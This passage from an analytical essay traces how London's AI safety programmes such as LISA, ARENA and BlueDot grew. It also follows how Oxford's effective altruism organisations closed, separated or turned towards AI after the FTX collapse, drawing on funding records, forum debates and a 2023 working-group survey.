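ARENA's third run took place there in January 2024. ARENA also planned an online version for people who couldn't attend. Within months of sharing the office with BlueDot, ARENA was hosting that version on BlueDot's course platform.

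In a fundraising appeal, LISA listed recent papers by authors who worked mainly from its office. They included *The Reversal Curse*, which showed that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A", and a paper on sparse autoencoders, a technique for separating out the concepts inside a language model. Both papers are influential, but they appeared in September 2023, the month LISA opened, so their authors must have done most of the work before then. The papers are better evidence that LISA attracted good researchers than that it made anyone more productive.

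### Why London and not Oxford or Berkeley

Fox and colleagues gave several reasons for choosing London. They said it was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices, naming Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Many researchers and software engineers there wanted to work on AI safety but couldn't or wouldn't move to California because of visas, partners or family. Researchers and policymakers were within half an hour of one another, and visitors from Europe and the rest of Britain could reach London easily.

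They also pointed out that the government had hosted the first AI safety summit, set up an AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and made immigration easier for researchers. The summit and the institute both date from November 2023, two months after LISA opened. The government had announced the summit that June, so the founders could expect it, but these were probably stronger reasons for expanding in London than for starting there.

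Visas seem to have mattered even before LISA existed. Fox and colleagues attributed MATS's regular London cohorts mainly to British immigration rules, which were easier than American ones. MATS was based in Berkeley and needed somewhere to put people who couldn't readily work in the US, so it had already rented desks in London. None of the reasons on the list concerns effective altruism. The old route had centred on Oxford because the movement's philosophers and charities were there, whereas LISA opened where the employers were.

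### The gap before a first job

LISA's model of the field divides a person's progress into phases, from being talented and motivated to producing important research. Fox and colleagues thought people got stuck between Phase 3 and Phase 4. They gave the example of a good researcher who has finished MATS or a relevant PhD but can't find a post because existing organisations and universities have so few.

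Such a person could carry on alone with a grant, but Fox and colleagues argued that this usually goes badly, since researchers working alone are less productive and have nobody to challenge their ideas. The person could start an organisation, but would need co-founders, a legal structure able to receive grants, and enough of a reputation to attract speakers and staff. An ordinary shared office doesn't help much either, because it's hard to discuss sensitive research there or to find someone who can spend ten minutes criticising a new idea.

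LISA proposed to fill these gaps with desks among other researchers, subsidies for those who couldn't pay, help with immigration, and year-long research fellowships for people who had already done strong work. It also planned to offer fiscal sponsorship, receiving and managing grants for projects with no legal body of their own. The basic office, with staff and room for 120 researchers, would cost about $1.22 million a year, or roughly $10,000 per researcher. Subsidised desks would raise this to $2.28 million, and ten research fellows to $3.74 million.

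Most of this makes it easier to keep working without a job. It creates new jobs only if some residents start organisations that hire, which does happen. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, went through MATS, which quotes him as believing that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without it. One successful founder can employ many people who would otherwise be out of work, but nobody has published how often residents start such organisations.

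Fox and colleagues also considered whether the best researchers would leave for industry. They were happy for residents to get safety jobs there, and thought LISA should support research directions that companies neglected. They also argued that the government's institute did not make LISA redundant, because the institute concentrated on testing the most advanced models, while LISA could house more fundamental research. One reader of the announcement objected on the EA Forum that AI was moving fast, while LISA's plan was a long series of stages with a single channel at the end and no alternative if that failed.

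### Who gets a desk

Under LISA's founding statement, admission depended on agreement with its mission, research competence and "cultural fit". LISA's research director and operations director decided together with an advisory board drawn from the member organisations, so existing tenants helped to choose new ones. Residents mostly needed a record of good AI safety research or a convincing reference, along with humility and curiosity. LISA asked people such as MATS mentors and PhD supervisors for references.

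These rules don't mention effective altruism, but they favour people whom the existing network can vouch for. A physicist with no contacts in the field would find it harder to get in than an equally able former MATS scholar.

LISA at first had affiliate, visiting, resident and organisation members. By late 2025 it had only visiting and organisation members, according to LISA's *Membership overview*. Visiting members are individuals, including people who mainly work elsewhere, who can use the communal areas and book a desk. Organisation members get fixed or bookable desks for their staff, can apply for private offices, and can run events or whole programmes in the building. LISA can withdraw anyone's membership at its discretion.

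The list no longer has a resident category for individuals, although the founding statement was largely about individuals who had finished their training and had nowhere to go. ARENA told applicants in 2026 that many independent researchers still worked at LISA, but joining a programme or an organisation now looks like the surer way to get a permanent desk.

LISA became a charity on 14 January 2025. Its legal name is Safe AI London Ltd, according to the Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, but the charity is separate from Arcadia's student programme, Safe AI London. Its purposes are to advance education in AI safety, through research and public debate, and to protect the public's safety and health by contributing to the safe development and regulation of AI. Arcadia's purposes are broad enough for it to return to other causes, but LISA's trustees would have to change its purposes before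 it could do the same.

LISA's founding mission was to improve the safety of advanced AI by "supporting and empowering individual researchers and small organisations". In a later strategy document, its mission is to advance AI safety "for the public benefit by supporting education and research". English charities must work for the public benefit, which probably explains the new wording.

### Several programmes in one building

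When LISA advertised for a chief executive in early 2025, it had five full-time staff and described the shared office as its main project. People affiliated with more than 50 other organisations and universities worked there. By 2026 the tenants included Apollo, BlueDot and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. LASR Labs and Pivotal Research also run their fellowships from the office. MATS still offered London places in 2026, but ARENA didn't include MATS in its examples of programmes at LISA, so the main MATS cohort in London may have moved elsewhere.

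Each programme has its own application form, selection process and funding, and no central body decides who goes from one to the next. But people from different programmes meet at the office. An ARENA participant may eat lunch beside a Pivotal fellow, who can explain what it takes to get in, and in the evening hear Hobbhahn speak about working at Apollo, whose staff have desks in the same building. Some weeks later the participant may apply to both. Former ARENA participants have gone on to MATS, LASR and Pivotal, and to engineering jobs at Apollo and the AI Security Institute.

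A person could spend five weeks on ARENA, nine weeks on a Pivotal fellowship and up to six months on an extension of the same project, which adds up to about nine months in one building before taking a job. On the older route, a student might have needed a university group in Cambridge, a conference in London and an institute in Oxford to meet the same range of people. People in the building can now have the kind of conversation that Rose's respondents found so useful every day at lunch.

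The ratings from ARENA's participants fit this account. In the eighth run, they rated the value of being at LISA 9.4 out of 10 on average. Of the 26, 21 gave it full marks, and the other five averaged about 7. Participants repeatedly mentioned lunch and dinner as the times when they learned most about the wider field. When asked for the most valuable thing they had gained, 18 named skills and knowledge and 12 named personal connections. Two people got into a hiring process as a direct result of being there.

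The scores should be discounted somewhat, because participants gave them on the last day of a free course that included meals and housing, and had no other office to compare with LISA's. The question was also about being "in-person at the LISA offices", so the scores combine the benefit of leaving home for five weeks with that of the building itself. A bootcamp in a hotel might have scored well too, though the remarks about mealtimes suggest that the other tenants added something.

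LISA's popularity is starting to cause problems. Participants in the previous run of the course had rated it 9.9, but in the summer of 2026 four participants complained that the workspace had become so crowded that they found it harder to concentrate. Talks took place next to the main working area, there was little room to move between desks, and some people had trouble with the new turnstile. Other participants liked the bustle. Having more tenants leads to more useful conversations, but also more noise for participants trying to learn reinforcement learning in a week.

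LISA has links to effective altruism. Fox and colleagues wanted to strengthen their partnerships with "similar centres". Their one British example was Trajan House, the Oxford office shared by EA organisations, and the others were American AI safety centres, including Constellation and FAR AI. More recently, LISA has advertised events including a talk on automating research into AI control, a fireside chat with William MacAskill, and a session for people who have just been to EA Global.

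## Did Oxford's EA organisations move away from the label?

ARENA and LISA had no past in effective altruism, unlike the organisations that built the movement in Oxford. By 2026 two of those organisations had closed, the legal body that several of them shared was breaking itself up, and 80,000 Hours had turned most of its effort towards AI. These cases have rather little in common, although together they look like a general retreat from effective altruism.

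| Body | What happened | "Effective altruism" in its name? |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Closed in April 2024 | Never |
| Global Priorities Institute | Closed in July 2025 | Never |
| Effective Ventures | Began making its projects independent in late 2023 | Until 2022 |
| 80,000 Hours | Narrowed to AI in March 2025, legally independent by May | Never |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Left the Future of Humanity Institute | Never |
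| Forethought | Now works on AI strategy | Never |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | Kept its name and its range of causes | Yes |

Of Oxford's EA organisations, only the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has "effective altruism" in its name today, so for the others the label mostly depends on how they describe themselves. An organisation moves away from the label if it chooses to stop calling itself effective altruist when it could continue. An institute does not make that choice when its university closes it, and a project that becomes its own charity may still describe itself as it did before.

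### Two institutes close

Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 for an initial three years. It belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, it attributed its closure to "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty.

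People who worked there describe much the same thing in stronger words. According to Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, Bostrom spoke of a "pressure to conform", and Anders Sandberg, a former senior research fellow, of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". A more forgiving passage, apparently from Sandberg's final report on the institute, appears in the LessWrong discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*. It compares the institute to a colourful fish that found a nook to hide in and then outgrew it. A growing organisation has to rebuild its own management and its relations with its neighbours, and on this account the institute didn't.

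Oxford has said much less, so the public account of the closure comes almost entirely from one side. The university called the decision "difficult" and praised the institute's contribution, in a statement that one person in the same discussion described as a "non-statement".

The timing suggests that for most of this period the faculty wasn't trying to distance itself from effective altruism. The freeze began two years before FTX failed, when EA still had a good reputation and generous donors. The decision on contracts came a year after FTX failed, and without knowing the faculty's reasons, outsiders can't rule out that the scandal made it easier. But the institute was already shrinking by then, because it hadn't been able to hire or raise money for three years.

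The institute still associated itself with effective altruism when it closed. Its closing statement lists effective altruism second, after existential risk, among the ideas the institute helped to start. The accompanying bibliography includes three papers by the philosopher Toby Ord under the heading of effective altruism. The statement also says that AI companies, government agencies and non-profits now pursue subjects that once struggled for a place in a single philosophy department.

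While it was open, the Global Priorities Institute described its work as "foundational academic research on how to do the most good". The page that replaced its website describes its subject in similar words, as unresolved questions that matter to "people seeking to do the most good", judged impartially. Both descriptions come very close to defining effective altruism without using the name. The books listed on the page include *Effective Altruism: Philosophical Issues* (2019) and *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* (2024).

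The institute closed at the end of July 2025. The page gives no reason, and nobody seems to have published one elsewhere. Lack of money is an obvious possibility, though the main funder, Open Philanthropy, continued its support after FTX collapsed. At some point after February 2023, it recommended two grants totalling £2,395,000 (about $3.1 million) for the institute's running costs. There is no public record of whether it declined to renew them, or whether the university, the staff or something else led to the closure.

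Neither closure is evidence that an Oxford body gave up the label, but the closures did change what a newcomer would find. In 2019 the university had two institutes where people worked full-time on questions that effective altruists cared about, and by August 2025 both had closed.

### Breaking up Effective Ventures

By 2022 the name "Centre for Effective Altruism" referred to both the umbrella charity named in the 2011 vote and the team inside it that ran conferences and supported groups. In September 2022 the umbrella charity changed its name to Effective Ventures. Effective Ventures' *CEA Ops is now EV Ops* says the board wanted "to avoid confusion" with the team of the same name, and describes the renamed body as a federation of projects "working to have a large positive impact in the world".

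This is the only case in Oxford of an organisation removing "effective altruism" from its own name. It happened two months before FTX collapsed, and the team that dealt with the EA community kept the old name, so it would be odd to call the change distancing.

The break-up of Effective Ventures came later and had a different cause. Until then, projects such as 80,000 Hours, CEA and Giving What We Can had their own staff, websites and leadership, but all of the projects were legally part of Effective Ventures, which consisted of two charities, one British and one American. A claim against the charities was therefore a problem for every project, including any that had never taken the money in dispute.

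The collapse of FTX made this worry real. In late 2023, Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* that the two charities had paid the FTX bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The law firm Mintz had conducted dozens of interviews for them and read tens of thousands of messages and documents. It found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud.

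The same announcement set out a plan to turn every project into an independent legal body over one to two years. The stated aim was to "decentralize the effective altruism ecosystem" and make it more resilient. Zachary Robinson, who announced the plan, conceded that the separation would cause some friction, since each project would need its own board, managers and administrative staff. He expected Effective Ventures to be very different afterwards, if it still existed.

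After the scandal, the umbrella body still used the label freely and presented the break-up as a way to make the movement sturdier. Robinson's next job was chief executive of CEA. It is therefore very unlikely that the people involved were trying to get away from effective altruism.

The reasons 80,000 Hours gave for leaving come closer to suggesting a move away from the label. In *Announcing our plan to become an independent organisation*, 80,000 Hours said its staff wanted a governing structure that fitted its purpose, systems that suited its employees, and less entanglement with other bodies, because it "raises financial, legal, and reputational risks". The word "reputational" suggests that someone was thinking about how the public saw the connection. But staff had considered leaving at various points over the previous three years, so the idea dates back to about 2020, and the risk they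 named was that of sharing a legal body with other organisations.

The new structure of 80,000 Hours doesn't look like a break with effective altruism either. 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that the separation was complete in May of that year. A non-profit company now runs the website, podcast, job board and advice service, while a registered charity receives donations and owns the intellectual property, including the 80,000 Hours name. When the separation finished, the charity's three trustees included Anna Weldon, CEA's chief operating officer, who also sits on the company's board, and a lawyer at Effective Ventures who was about to move to CEA. The organisation said it didn't expect independence to change its programmes.

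Open Philanthropy, the movement's usual funder, helped pay for CEA's own separation. Its *Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs* (2024) records a grant of $460,000 to the British charity and another to its American sister organisation.

Effective Ventures' decision to sell Wytham Abbey does look like a response to embarrassment, or at least to cost. The abbey, a large old house outside Oxford, served as a venue for events. *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* explains that the board chose to sell it after hearing from its major donors. The sale went through on 11 November 2025. The movement lost a conspicuous building, but the proceeds went to charities that the sellers considered high-impact, in keeping with effective altruism.

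### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

Of these organisations, 80,000 Hours changed most for newcomers. It had long been one of the main ways into effective altruism, and had moved from Oxford to London.

*80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025), published on 20 March 2025, announced that the organisation would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its legal separation from Effective Ventures was still two months from completion, so independence can't have been a condition of the change.

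Staff at 80,000 Hours thought it plausible that the leading AI companies would develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have guessed five years earlier. If that's right, the next few years are a chance to influence how it goes, before laws and norms settle. They also thought that few people were working on the problem relative to the risk, and that 80,000 Hours lacked the writers and researchers to cover AI well while also covering everything else. The argument depends mostly on the 2030 date. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 could accept the other points and still want an advice service that covers pandemics and global poverty as much as AI.

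The change affected some services more than others. Advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI, so their work changed little. The job board would still list other jobs but set a higher bar for them. The podcast would cover a narrower range of topics, and readers could expect no new articles on subjects unrelated to AGI "for the foreseeable future". The staff said they would judge work by how much it helps AI go better, rather than how closely it relates to AI, so some work on engineered pandemics still qualified. Old material would stay online but be less prominent. The staff also went ahead with a book version of the general career guide, which was nearly ready and already had a publisher.

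80,000 Hours said explicitly that this change of focus was not a change of values, and answered "Yes!" to its own question of whether EA values were still important. It had used those values to reach the decision, which it defended as the best choice even from a "cause-impartial" point of view, one with no prior loyalty to any cause. One example it gave of where EA habits of thought mattered most was a job at an AI company, where a well-meaning person can do a lot of accidental harm and needs to keep asking whether the work is doing good.

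80,000 Hours did make one commitment that loosened its tie to effective altruism. Its staff said it would now focus less on building the EA community in general, and they pointed people with other interests to CEA, Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers. This matters more than any change of wording because 80,000 Hours had brought so many people into the movement.

The organisation's description of its work also changed. In December 2023 it said it helped people to "have high-impact careers". In May 2025 it said it had sharpened its focus on "careers that can help make AI go well". Neither phrase mentions effective altruism, so the label was already absent from its plainest public description by 2023.

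### The argument on the EA Forum

Effective altruists on the EA Forum worried more about losing the service than about losing the label. In the longest comment that 80,000 Hours answered, Rocky found the new direction valuable but was "deeply saddened" that the old organisation would no longer exist. It had thirteen years of refinement, a high place in search results and its readers' trust, which smaller projects couldn't quickly replace. Rocky also argued that the shift might be a mistake even on its own terms, because if transformative AI is five years away, the world needs its specialists in nuclear risk and biosecurity to do their best work now, including those who don't believe in short timelines.

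Rocky, an admirer of 80,000 Hours, suggested that it keep its name for the broad service and start the AI work under a new one. 80,000 Hours was changing its work under the same name, whereas groups in London had changed their names but at first kept doing the same work.

80,000 Hours replied that it might still create a separate website, but that it had to decide how to use its staff time and existing site, and wanted to be honest with readers about what it thought was the most important problem in the world. It had ranked AI first since 2016, so it saw a smaller change than Rocky did. It conceded that a narrower service might lose part of its traditional audience, which could even reduce its effect on AI.

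I think Rocky has the stronger argument about continuity. Ranking one problem first while writing about a dozen others is quite different from writing about only one, for a reader who cares about one of the others. But 80,000 Hours has a fair reply on honesty, because it would have been a little misleading for its front page to suggest a balanced range of problems when most of its staff believed that AI was the urgent one.

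Other readers worried about whether the change could be reversed. The commenter untanglerfish asked 80,000 Hours to commit publicly to going back to a broader focus if, for example, AI investment fell below a stated sum or models failed a chosen benchmark by 2030. In its announcement, 80,000 Hours promised only to work out which signs would show that the plan was failing, and said the threshold for changing course would be fairly high. A newcomer to the movement estimated in *80,000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* that roughly 80% of new podcasts and content were about AGI. The newcomer thought the shift might be justified but was wary of "the lack of transparency and input". Some critics also thought that 80,000 Hours had stopped comparing causes.

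### Bodies named for their subject

The Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies how governments, companies and international bodies should handle advanced AI, had no EA name to replace. It developed inside the Future of Humanity Institute and became independent, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*. The institute's bibliography lists Allan Dafoe's *AI governance: a research agenda* from 2018, so the subject was established there well before FTX collapsed. The centre also had a practical reason to leave, since the faculty's hiring freeze applied to groups inside the institute from 2020.

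Forethought has shifted more. The old Forethought Foundation supported the same kind of research as the Global Priorities Institute, and Effective Ventures' staff administered it. The present Forethought calls itself a centre for AI strategy. William MacAskill is a senior research fellow there, and his recent papers include *The importance of AI character* and *Concrete Projects in AGI Preparedness*. In June 2026 he published *Risk-Averse AIs* with Elliott Thornley, who had worked at the Global Priorities Institute on how to design an AI that doesn't resist being switched off. Part of the closed institute's research has therefore continued under the label of AI strategy.

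Forethought is open about its connection to effective altruism. Its staff profile *William MacAskill* describes him as a co-founder of Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Global Priorities Institute. But a visitor who reads only Forethought's name and paper titles would take it, mostly correctly, for an AI think tank.

### The organisation that kept the name

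When the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) looked for a new chief executive, its board was open to other directions for the organisation. Robinson got the job and chose to keep the old name. In *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA*, Robinson (2024) argued that effective altruism is larger than any one cause: "EA is not AI safety; EA is not longtermism; EA is not effective giving". He saw the movement's value in asking how one can best help others and in offering tools for working on that question. A movement that had settled on a single answer would have less reason to exist, because people who already accept that answer can join an organisation devoted to it.

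This suits the AI safety programmes. If the leading EA organisation says that effective altruism and AI safety are different things, then an AI safety course that doesn't mention effective altruism is consistent with that distinction.

Promoting a question without favouring one answer is harder in practice. According to a summary of a talk by CEA's chief executive, *Three journeys for effective altruism*, AI safety remains the most featured cause. CEA can sincerely promote effective altruism as a question while its conferences and forum give more space to AI safety than to any other answer, and newcomers will notice AI safety first.

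On 28 March 2025, Robinson and Howie (2025) set out a two-year strategy for the Centre for Effective Altruism in *Stewardship*. The Centre would operate as one body "rather than winding down, breaking up or renaming the organization", which shows that people had at least considered renaming it. It also promised not to narrow to a single cause, as 80,000 Hours had done eight days earlier when it announced its turn to AI. The two organisations had begun in Oxford under one charity.

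The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) reports that the choice has worked so far. *Building sustainable momentum* says that the number of people taking part in CEA's programmes rose by 20–25% in the strategy's first year, against a target of 7.5–10%, with no increase in spending. These are CEA's own figures, and the growth starts from a low point because participation had fallen moderately in 2023 and 2024. Still, they are evidence against the idea that the name had become unusable.

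### MacAskill's third way

Fourteen years after the vote on the name, MacAskill (2025) argued in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* about what effective altruism should stand for once the AI safety movement no longer needed it. He began with two views he had heard. Some people thought EA was a "legacy movement" that would fade as AI safety grew, and others wanted it to return to causes such as global health and animal welfare.

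He rejected both. In his view effective altruists should take on the task of making the transition to a society with AGI go well, and should go far beyond what people usually mean by AI safety. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* lists several neglected areas:

- the welfare of AI systems, in case they can be harmed
- the character that developers give them
- persuasion by AI and the damage it could do to public reasoning
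- the concentration of power in a few human hands.

He thought that people moving into these areas would be "generally more valuable than marginal technical safety or safety governance". By "marginal" he meant the next person to join, so technical safety could still be more important overall.

The same appeal to neglectedness first led effective altruists to AI. By 2025 people who wanted to do technical safety research could apply to half a dozen programmes in London, but those who wanted to work on AI character had few places to go. MacAskill also compared the job to that of the Enlightenment thinkers, who helped to build the institutions of the modern world, and *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* refers to "a second Enlightenment".

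The proposal shares a weakness with the old argument for AI risk, which scored worst on whether extra work would achieve anything. MacAskill says that focusing on a neglected area could be the most valuable thing a person does if they can make it "more concrete and tractable". Areas are often neglected because there is nothing obvious to do in them, so that condition is hard to meet. He is also recommending much of what is studied at Forethought, where he works. He may have chosen his workplace by the same argument, which would be consistent, or the argument may make his workplace's research look more valuable than it is.

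MacAskill agrees with Robinson that effective altruism is wider than AI safety, but Robinson defines the movement by a question, while MacAskill would give it a mission in which nearly every item concerns AI. If EA groups follow MacAskill, they'll spend more time on AI at a time when the main AI safety courses have stopped mentioning EA.

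## Why did the EA label give way?

By mid-2024 most of the British programmes had settled on names without "effective altruism" in them. Four things could have pushed them that way. FTX's collapse damaged EA's reputation. ChatGPT made people willing to sign up for AI programmes without any prior introduction to philosophy. The British government took up AI safety in 2023, which gave the programmes an audience of officials. And Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of this work, may have preferred to fund programmes named after a cause.

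The first three all fall between November 2022 and November 2023, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. But the dates do rule out FTX and the government as reasons for BlueDot Impact's choice of name.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer 2021 | Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge starts thinking about alternative names |
| August 2022 | Erwan and two colleagues found BlueDot Impact |
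| September 2022 | The umbrella charity in Oxford becomes Effective Ventures; the London EA Hub registers as a company |
| November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy on the 11th; OpenAI releases ChatGPT on the 30th |
| March 2023 | Open Philanthropy convenes a working group on EA outreach |
| June 2023 | The government announces an AI safety summit; LISA's founders form its company |
| November 2023 | The summit takes place and the AI Safety Institute opens; the London EA Hub becomes Arcadia Impact |
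| 2024 | The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative becomes Pivotal Research; EA Cambridge becomes Meridian |
| March 2025 | 80,000 Hours turns to AI |
| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving |

Only three of these bodies removed "effective altruism" from their names. Effective Ventures did so two months before FTX failed, the London EA Hub a year after, and EA Cambridge eighteen months after. There was no rush of new names in the winter of 2022–23, which suggests that the scandal had not made the words unusable.

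This doesn't rule out the FTX collapse as a cause. Small organisations can take a long time to agree on a name. An organisation founded in 2023 could also avoid the EA label from the start, as ARENA and LISA did, which would leave no renaming to find.

### When BlueDot chose its name

Erwan replied to the concern about a name clash with the Canadian company BlueDot underneath BlueDot Impact's announcement. He also wrote that he had started thinking about alternative names in the summer of 2021 and that the team had considered many since then. The people they surveyed overwhelmingly preferred "BlueDot Impact".

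Erwan must have written the announcement between September and the end of December 2022, because he mentioned discussing the clash with the other BlueDot "in August and September of this year" and he co-founded the organisation in 2022. Hear This Idea's podcast episode *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022) introduced him as a co-founder on 30 November. BlueDot's team was still calling BlueDot Impact a new project when it opened applications for the next alignment course, on 13 December according to the EA Forum (2022).

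FTX went bankrupt in the middle of that period, so the announcement may have come shortly before or after the bankruptcy. The order hardly matters for the choice of name. The team discussed the clash in August, so they must already have had the name in mind while FTX was still EA's most celebrated funder.

Erwan's other comments, which seem to date from before the collapse, explain what he thought was wrong with an EA name. He was frustrated that EA outreach began with moral beliefs that people didn't need to take up useful work. He thought engineers and entrepreneurs were often less interested in philosophy, and that starting there could put them off when the movement needed more of them. He wanted funders to consider paying for student groups devoted to a single cause. His own organisation already had full-time staff assigned to separate causes, including AI safety, biosecurity and alternative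 proteins, and EA donors had supported it generously.

He saw a risk in this as well. Some careers require people to keep rethinking their aims, and shared moral beliefs help people working on different causes to cooperate. So he wanted student organisers to attract people first and then find out who enjoyed thinking hard about how to do the most good, rather than avoid philosophy altogether.

A programme might drop the EA framing because that framing attracts the wrong mix of people, even when EA's reputation is at its height. This explanation is separate from the other four, and for BlueDot it fits the dates better than any explanation based on events after November 2022.

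### How much FTX damaged the name

Effective altruists thought FTX's collapse had changed things. The EA Forum's archive for early December 2022 includes the launch of a survey on the community's response to FTX, a much-discussed post about EA's media policy, and a question about what specific changes the community should make, which drew 172 comments. On 12 December, when news of Bankman-Fried's arrest reached the Forum, one contributor suggested that EA was probably going through "evaporative cooling", in which the least committed members leave first after a scandal, so those who remain are more devoted on average.

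A survey of the community can't show how the movement looked to outsiders, and the damage to its reputation among them probably varied with the audience. An eighteen-year-old who had never heard of EA had no opinion of it to revise, but a civil servant who looked it up in 2023 before accepting a place on a course would soon have come across Bankman-Fried. If so, programmes for professionals had more reason to avoid the label than programmes for students, which fits Arcadia Impact, where the EA label lasted longest in programmes for beginners.

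After the scandal, participation in the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes fell for two years and then grew again under the old name. This suggests a setback that EA could recover from. Both the scandal and competition from AI safety courses may have contributed to the fall.

### What ChatGPT and the government changed

ChatGPT affected organisers within days. By 5 December 2022, EA Forum contributors were asking how to pitch AI safety now that ChatGPT existed, and whether it had changed anyone's timelines (estimates of when AGI will arrive).

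An EA introduction used to persuade students that AI was worth worrying about, which an AI course couldn't easily do for itself. After ChatGPT, newspapers did some of that persuading. People arrived already curious about AI, and spending seven weeks on topics such as charities and population ethics was more likely to put them off. This is a good explanation for the growth of the AI programmes and for the mid-career applicants whom Joe Hardie of Arcadia noticed, but it doesn't explain well why a separately named course existed, because EA Cambridge had been running one since 2021.

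Any government influence came later still. BlueDot was teaching British policymakers in 2023 and moved to London that year. LISA's founders formed their company in the month that the government announced its summit, so they had probably planned it earlier. The London EA Hub became Arcadia Impact less than a fortnight after the summit ended, which is too soon for the summit itself to have prompted the change, though the months of publicity beforehand could have had some influence. None of these organisations seems to have cited the government as a reason for its name.

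The government probably did more to keep the new names in place than to bring them about. Once the AI Safety Institute was hiring, a course could lead to a civil service job, and its graduates would put it on their CVs. A government recruiter would readily understand a course title about AI safety but would need one about altruism explained.

### The working group of 2023

The clearest record of what EA's leaders wanted dates from March 2023, the spring after FTX collapsed, when Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy convened a working group on whether the movement should recruit less under the name of EA and more under the names of particular causes. FTX, rapid progress in AI and growing mainstream acceptance of AI risk had all prompted the discussion, so even the people closest to it did not attribute the change to a single event.

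Berger invited Claire Zabel and James Snowden of Open Philanthropy, Max Dalton and Nicole Ross of the Centre for Effective Altruism, Niel Bowerman of 80,000 Hours, and William MacAskill, who was then at the Global Priorities Institute. Another Open Philanthropy staff member organised the work and took part. The members wrote memos before the first session and gathered a little evidence on how key audiences saw EA after FTX. They met only twice, partly because they found it harder than expected to identify disagreements that would affect what anyone did.

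They then filled in an anonymous survey about the ideas that had come up. They rated most of the proposals on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 10 (strong agreement), with 5 as neutral.

| Proposal or question | Ratings out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Move outreach from EA towards causes (5 = no change, 10 = causes only) | Mostly 6–8, one 3 |
| Damage to the EA brand (5 = moderate, 10 = catastrophic) | 3–6, mean 4.5, most often 4 |
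| Stop using the term "effective altruism" | 0–3 |
| Replace at least one EA Global with a conference on existential or AI risk | 7–9, mean 7.9 |
| Stop running EA Global, at least in its current form | 1–3 |
| Run only conferences about specific causes or questions | Three at 6–9, five at 1–4 |
| Stop funding organisers of EA groups | Seven at 1–3, one 5 |
| Fund promising AI safety community projects generously | Seven at 7–9, one neutral |
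| Avoid big media campaigns about EA itself | Seven at 6–8, one 4 |
| Rename the EA Forum without "EA", for example "MoreGood" | Three at 6–8, five at 1–4 |
| 80,000 Hours should be more explicit about its longtermist focus | Five at 6–10, two at 2–4, one neutral |
| Much EA outreach understates its concern with existential risk, to a problematic degree | Six at 6–8, two at 3 |
| Open Philanthropy should have a separate programme for EA as a principle | Five at 6–9, two at 2–4, one neutral |

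On the main question, a rating of 5 meant no change, so scores of 6 to 8 meant a definite but limited shift. Several members worried about going too far and cutting outreach that had worked well. Almost everyone wanted to keep paying EA group organisers, and nobody wanted to give up the term "effective altruism", although three would have removed it from the Forum's name. Members thought the damage to the brand was real but slightly less than moderate.

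Six of the eight thought that a significant part of EA outreach understated how much concern about existential risk motivated it. Someone who believes this has a reason unrelated to scandal to prefer a course called "AI safety" to a general introduction that reaches the subject in week five, because the course's name is more honest about its purpose.

### What eight people's ratings can show

Eight people answered the survey, presumably the seven guests and organisers plus Berger. Four of them worked for Open Philanthropy. The others worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and the Global Priorities Institute, all of which Open Philanthropy funded. In the summer of 2022, Open Philanthropy had given 80,000 Hours $3 million for marketing alone. None of the eight ran a student group or had come to AI safety from outside effective altruism.

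The ratings are poor evidence about public opinion. The members knew a great deal about donors and fellow leaders, but much less about potential applicants, such as an engineer in Leeds deciding whether to click on a course advertisement. The average of 4.5 for brand damage is their guess, and it would have been 4.75 if one of them had answered two points higher. Because the survey was anonymous, it's impossible to tell whether the only 3 on the main question came from the funder or from someone whose organisation had most to lose.

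They are much better evidence about intentions, because these people could act on their views. Much of what they favoured then happened. AI safety programmes got more money, EA Global and the EA groups carried on, and 80,000 Hours became much more explicit about its priorities.

The working group probably didn't cause the shift, as it had no authority to decide anything. According to the summary of its work, Open Philanthropy's longtermist community-building team expected to spend proportionally more on building fields around particular causes and less on EA, and this change was already under way independently of the group's discussions. The team still planned to invest meaningfully in EA and hadn't decided how far to move. The Centre for Effective Altruism was looking into making one of the next year's conferences explicitly about existential risk, partly at Open Philanthropy's prompting.

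An organiser from EA NYC, the New York group, objected that funders seemed ready to replace regional groups with new bodies devoted to one cause. A regional group might have spent years building up contacts, staff and know-how, and the organiser argued that funders could have paid it to run the new programme. The organiser also wanted people who met newcomers every week to have a say in such discussions. Arcadia Impact in London is a partial counterexample, since it was a regional group of this kind and did get the money to run AI programmes itself.

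### The grants

Open Philanthropy's grants give a second way to test the funder's influence, because each came with a short statement of purpose.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| London EA Hub | Nov 2022 | $445,000 | EA groups at London universities |
| Arcadia Impact (the same body) | Nov 2023 | £318,410 | EA and AI safety groups at four universities, and a coworking space |
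| Arcadia Impact | Oct 2024 | £1,256,600 | LEAH office, EA groups, AI safety projects |
| LASR Labs | (not dated) | £230,010 | A fellowship for moving into AI safety careers |
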